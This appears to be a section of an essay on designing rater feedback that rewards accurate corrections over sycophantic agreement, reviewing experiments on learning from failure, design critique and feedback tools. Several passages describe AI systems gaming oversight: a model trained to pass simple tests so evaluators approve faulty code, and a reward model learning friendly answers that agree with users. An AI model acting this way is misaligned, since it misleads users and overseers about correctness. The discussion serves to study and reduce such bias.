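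*You Think Failure Is Hard?* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2022) gives two reasons why people struggle to learn from failure. Failure threatens their egos, so they stop paying attention to it. Learning from it also takes more thought, because they have to work out what is right from being told that something else is wrong.

*Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) repeated the task in two preregistered experiments with 260 people each and found the same effect both times. The researchers also tried to reduce the effect. In the first experiment, everyone could earn between 50 cents and $2. Half the participants read that they would gain 50 cents for each correct test answer, while the others read that they had $2 and would lose 50 cents for each error. In the second, half the participants saw the correct answer as well as whether their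 guess was right. Guessing on the test would give a score of 50%.

| Condition | Test score after "incorrect" | Test score after "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay described as a gain | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Pay described as a loss | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Verdict only | 61.6% | 86.2% |
| Verdict and correct answer | 74.8% | 84.9% |

Describing participants' pay as a loss clearly narrowed the gap. This complicates the advice to present everything as a gain, although the description applied to the pay, not the correction. A developer could show raters what they gain from a correction and still describe the bonus for gold questions as money they could lose.

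Showing the correct answer cut the gap from about 25 points to 10, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. But the planned test of whether the gap had changed was not significant either (p = 0.084) until Keith and colleagues adjusted for participants' negative emotions and their attitudes to errors. The result is promising but needs to be replicated.

*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more preregistered experiments, with 1,306 people. People again learned less from failure than from success, whether the message referred to "your answer" or "the answer" and whether they expected the task to be easy or hard. So a developer probably can't follow Kluger and DeNisi's advice about attention just by deleting "your". The disadvantage disappeared when the task followed a rule and participants received brief instructions about it after the feedback. In some conditions, those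 who had failed then learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

*Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026), a review of this research, adds that people usually learn more by trying to answer a question, failing and then seeing the answer than by reading the question and answer together. They are especially likely to learn from an error when they were confident in their answer. This is encouraging for correcting popular misconceptions, which people often hold with confidence.

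But guessing the meaning of an invented symbol is very different from defending a belief. Keith and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no reason to feel they should have known better, and may not have felt they had failed. People can also learn from a correction and still resent it, so we can't predict from these experiments how Priya would vote.

### Telling raters about their own mistakes

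This research applies more directly when a developer tells raters that they have misjudged a gold question. Suppose Ben picked the answer that wrongly sided with the tenant. If the developer tells him only "Incorrect", he has to work out why. It would be better to tell him that the cited section covers commercial leases, so the other answer was right, and that he should check which tenancies a law applies to before relying on it. He could then judge a new pair that needs the same check.

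The rule has to be based on evidence, and some practice pairs, like some gold questions, need a user who is right. Raters should also judge practice pairs before they see the solutions, since Fishbach's review suggests they would learn less from a manual of solved examples.

When people fail, Fishbach recommends asking them to advise someone else, which makes them think about the material while letting them feel competent. This might suit Carla, who wants her colleagues to think she is never wrong. After missing a gold question, she could write a tip for new raters about that kind of mistake. Writing a tip would be easier for her than a public error count, which would draw attention to her reputation. Fishbach notes that experts are less likely than other people to avoid news of their failures and sometimes seek it out, so experienced raters may need less of this care.

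A developer could also show raters their scores before and after training, but scores from short tests are unreliable. If a rater's true accuracy stays at 70% and she answers 20 gold questions each week, her score will change by at least ten percentage points from one week to the next about 60% of the time. If she were congratulated on an improvement of that size, the improvement would usually be due to luck. A message about a specific mistake avoids this problem.

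### Judging comments on a flyer

The closest available test of how people rate criticism after seeing how it affected their work is an experiment in graphic design. In *Ask Me or Tell Me?*, Lekschas, Ampanavos and colleagues (2021) asked 36 people, most of whom had never done professional design work, to create a flyer for a rowing club's open day. Crowd workers commented on each flyer, and the designers received five of the comments, then revised their work.

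One group of designers received statements, such as "This image is not relevant to the event". Another received open questions, such as "What made you choose this image?". The third received a question first and then a statement about the same problem. After submitting their revisions, all the designers saw the comments again beside their original and revised flyers and rated how useful each comment had been.

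Eight design experts rated the improvement from 1 to 7. Flyers improved most in the group that received questions followed by statements, averaging 4.77, compared with 4.41 for statements alone and 4.32 for questions alone. These differences were statistically significant but small for groups of 12 people. They could reach significance only if the analysis counted each expert's rating separately, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

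The three groups of designers did not differ significantly in how useful they found the comments or how they judged the tone, even though their flyers had improved by different amounts and they had both versions in front of them. The difference in improvement may have been too small to notice, and 36 people are too few to rule out a modest effect on the ratings.

Since every designer saw both flyers, the experiment can't show whether the side-by-side view raised or lowered the ratings. To find out, half of the designers would have had to rate the comments without it.

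The experiment suggests beginning a correction with a question. When crowd workers turned negative statements into questions, the average tone, scored automatically from −1 to 1, rose from −0.34 to +0.07. An assistant could ask Priya what price she gets when she adds 25% to £60. It should then explain the error, because questions alone led to the smallest improvement, though not significantly smaller than that from statements alone.

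Earlier research that Lekschas and colleagues review shows why the rating matters as well as the revision. People who make things tend to prefer positive comments, but less positive comments are associated with more rounds of revision. In one study, comments seemed most useful when they were neutral or very mildly negative in tone. This roughly matches Yu and Rau's finding that people trust an assistant most when its replies are neutral or mildly supportive.

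None of the experiments described in this section measured agreement bias. A test that did would give people mixed pairs about their own mistakes, with a plain vote for half of them and a before-and-after display for the rest. It would also need pairs in which the user was right.

### Marked changes, tests and later votes

A side-by-side view works best when it marks every change and gives the reason for it. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people were more receptive to corrections of their wording when the corrections seemed collaborative and respectful. They lost trust when an explanation did not match the revised sentence, and some objected that well-meant edits had flattened their voice or removed details they cared about. Priya's table avoids that kind of loss because it changes one number and keeps her target the same.

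For code, the display could show a test that failed before the correction and passes afterwards. This is better evidence than a polished explanation, as long as the assistant did not write or edit the test. The test also has to be demanding. Wen and colleagues trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, and evaluators then approved more of its faulty programs.

Writing has no such test, so a developer might show a score from an AI grader instead. That score could rise for the wrong reason, such as added length. The gain may also be too small to impress anyone, as it was in the email study by Naveed and Fain.

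The developer can also delay the vote until the user has revised the work. This is simpler than hindsight feedback because nobody has to wait to see whether the revised work succeeds in practice. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students chose which of eight AI suggestions to adopt, received a revised draft, and only then reflected on its quality and on how well it expressed what they had wanted to say. The same sequence would suit a rating screen, because people would base their votes on the finished work rather than on their first reaction to a list of faults.

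But delaying the vote changes who votes. Suppose 100 users receive a correction, 40 dismiss it and leave, and 54 of the other 60 approve of it after revising their work. The measured approval rate is 90%, although only 54% of the users who received the correction approved of it. To avoid this overestimate, the developer has to count the people who left.

Agreement bias can also affect which edits people accept. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an AI tended to accept suggestions that matched their stance, or at least did not contradict it. Some praised the AI's sentences regardless of the opinions in them. An assistant trained on accepted edits could therefore learn to improve the prose but leave mistaken arguments uncorrected.

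### Asking about correctness and tone separately

A single vote forces raters to combine whether an answer is right with whether it is pleasant. Separate questions let Priya report that a correction was accurate but rude. Some evidence suggests that people can tell such qualities apart. In the experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people chose between three assistants. Those who picked the sycophantic one felt best understood by it, but were not significantly more likely than the others to report that their choice gave the most useful advice.

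Separate questions help only if the developer gives correctness enough weight. Suppose raters give a blunt correction 4 out of 5 for correctness and 2 for tone, and give a flattering answer 2 for correctness and 5 for tone. If correctness has weight $w$ and tone has weight $1-w$, the correction wins when

$$4w + 2(1-w) > 2w + 5(1-w)$$

which simplifies to $w > 0.6$. With equal weights, the flattering answer still wins by 3.5 to 3. A developer could also require an answer to reach a certain standard of correctness before its tone counts at all. Neither method helps if raters think the flattering answer is correct, or if their liking for it raises the correctness score they give.

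*LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints* (Wei, Ebrahimi Pourasad and Maalej, 2026) used a more detailed set of scales for before-and-after images. The paper's tool takes a user's complaint about an app's screen, such as text that is too small, and generates three revised versions for the user to choose from. To compare image models, two of the researchers ranked the revised screens as a user would. They also scored each screen on whether it fixed the problem, left everything else unchanged and avoided introducing new problems. The three weaker models at least partly fixed the problem in only 25 to 53% of the screens.

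These scales would also work well for corrections of text or code. A rater could report that a revised essay reads better but still contains the false claim, or that the revision removed the claim but also a good paragraph. The comparison is limited, though, because users of Wei and colleagues' tool are complaining about somebody else's design, and the screen is revised in line with their complaint. Their reactions therefore don't show how people respond when an AI revises their own work.

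Commercial products mostly collect much simpler feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were the most common format, sometimes followed by a list of reasons or a text box. The products almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback much less often, or in less detail. That is a missed opportunity, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to an unwelcome correction could explain what made it worth hearing.

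The researchers also tested a new feedback tool with 13 eBay users. Most liked having a list of ready-made reasons, but most also thought they could choose only one or weren't sure whether they could choose more. Someone who found an answer accurate but unfriendly might have reported only one of those judgments. Users also disagreed about whether the thumbs rated the latest answer or the whole feature. One user said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

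Detailed scales therefore suit paid raters better than ordinary users, who might manage two short questions about whether the answer was correct and whether they liked how it was phrased. Frik and colleagues studied how easy feedback tools are to use but did not test whether a better tool makes votes more accurate.

### Credit for changing one's mind

On ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view changes, even slightly, can award a "delta" to the commenter who changed it and explain what changed. The forum displays each commenter's total number of deltas beside their name. The practice makes it normal to admit a change of mind, although the credit goes to the commenter.

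An assistant could have a similar button, labelled "This changed my mind". After seeing the table, Priya could click the button to credit a correction she had not enjoyed. It would also help the developer find conversations in which a user accepted a correction, which a thumbs-up doesn't reveal.

But the button records any change of mind, including a change from a right answer to a wrong one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the advisors who talked people out of right answers would have collected many deltas. Training an assistant on such a button would reward it for changing people's minds, whether or not they had been wrong. It would be safer to use the button to flag conversations for an informed rater to check.

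Paying raters for changing their verdicts would create the same problem. Maya should earn as much credit for rejecting an unsound correction as for accepting a sound one.

### When an improvement is only an appearance

A before-and-after display can lead people to assume that the later version is better. If the assistant tells Priya to add 30%, her new price is £78, which looks like progress from £75 but is still wrong. The last row of the table makes the error visible because it shows how far the price is from her target. Raters wouldn't see the error if the display showed only the two prices or a tidier version of her spreadsheet. Many tasks have no target as clear as £80, and for those tasks raters may judge the revised version by how polished it looks.

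Gentle wording can mislead the reward model in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone reduced the advantage that sycophantic replies had in ratings, so it seems sensible to make corrections warm. But suppose agreeing with the user adds 0.405 to an answer's score, as it does when 60% of raters prefer agreement, and presenting an answer as a friendly improvement adds 0.606. If only the corrections have the friendly presentation, the gap is

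$$0.405 - 0.606 = -0.201$$

so raters pick the agreeing answer 45% of the time. By the measure in the first section, the raters now favour correction.

However, the reward model may learn both preferences, and the assistant can satisfy both by writing a friendly answer that agrees. It might tell Priya that her plan is already good and offer a cleaner version with the same 25% increase. That answer again leads an equally friendly correction by 0.405 and wins 60% of the time, because the raters' underlying preference for agreement hasn't changed.

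A developer can guard against this by varying tone separately from content, so that raters see friendly and plain versions of both answers. The reward model can then learn how much tone and content each contribute to the ratings. If agreement still raises the score when both answers are equally friendly, the gentle wording has hidden the bias without removing it. Considerate wording is still worthwhile, since users may be more willing to read a correction phrased that way.

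Moral and personal disputes are harder because they often have no visible before and after. If a user has quarrelled with a flatmate, an assistant can put an angry draft message beside a calmer one, and most raters will probably see an improvement. It can also show that the calmer draft includes something the flatmate did that the angry one left out. But the user may really want to know whether they owe an apology, and nothing like the £80 target can settle that. An apology counts as the improved version only if someone has already decided that the user was in the wrong.
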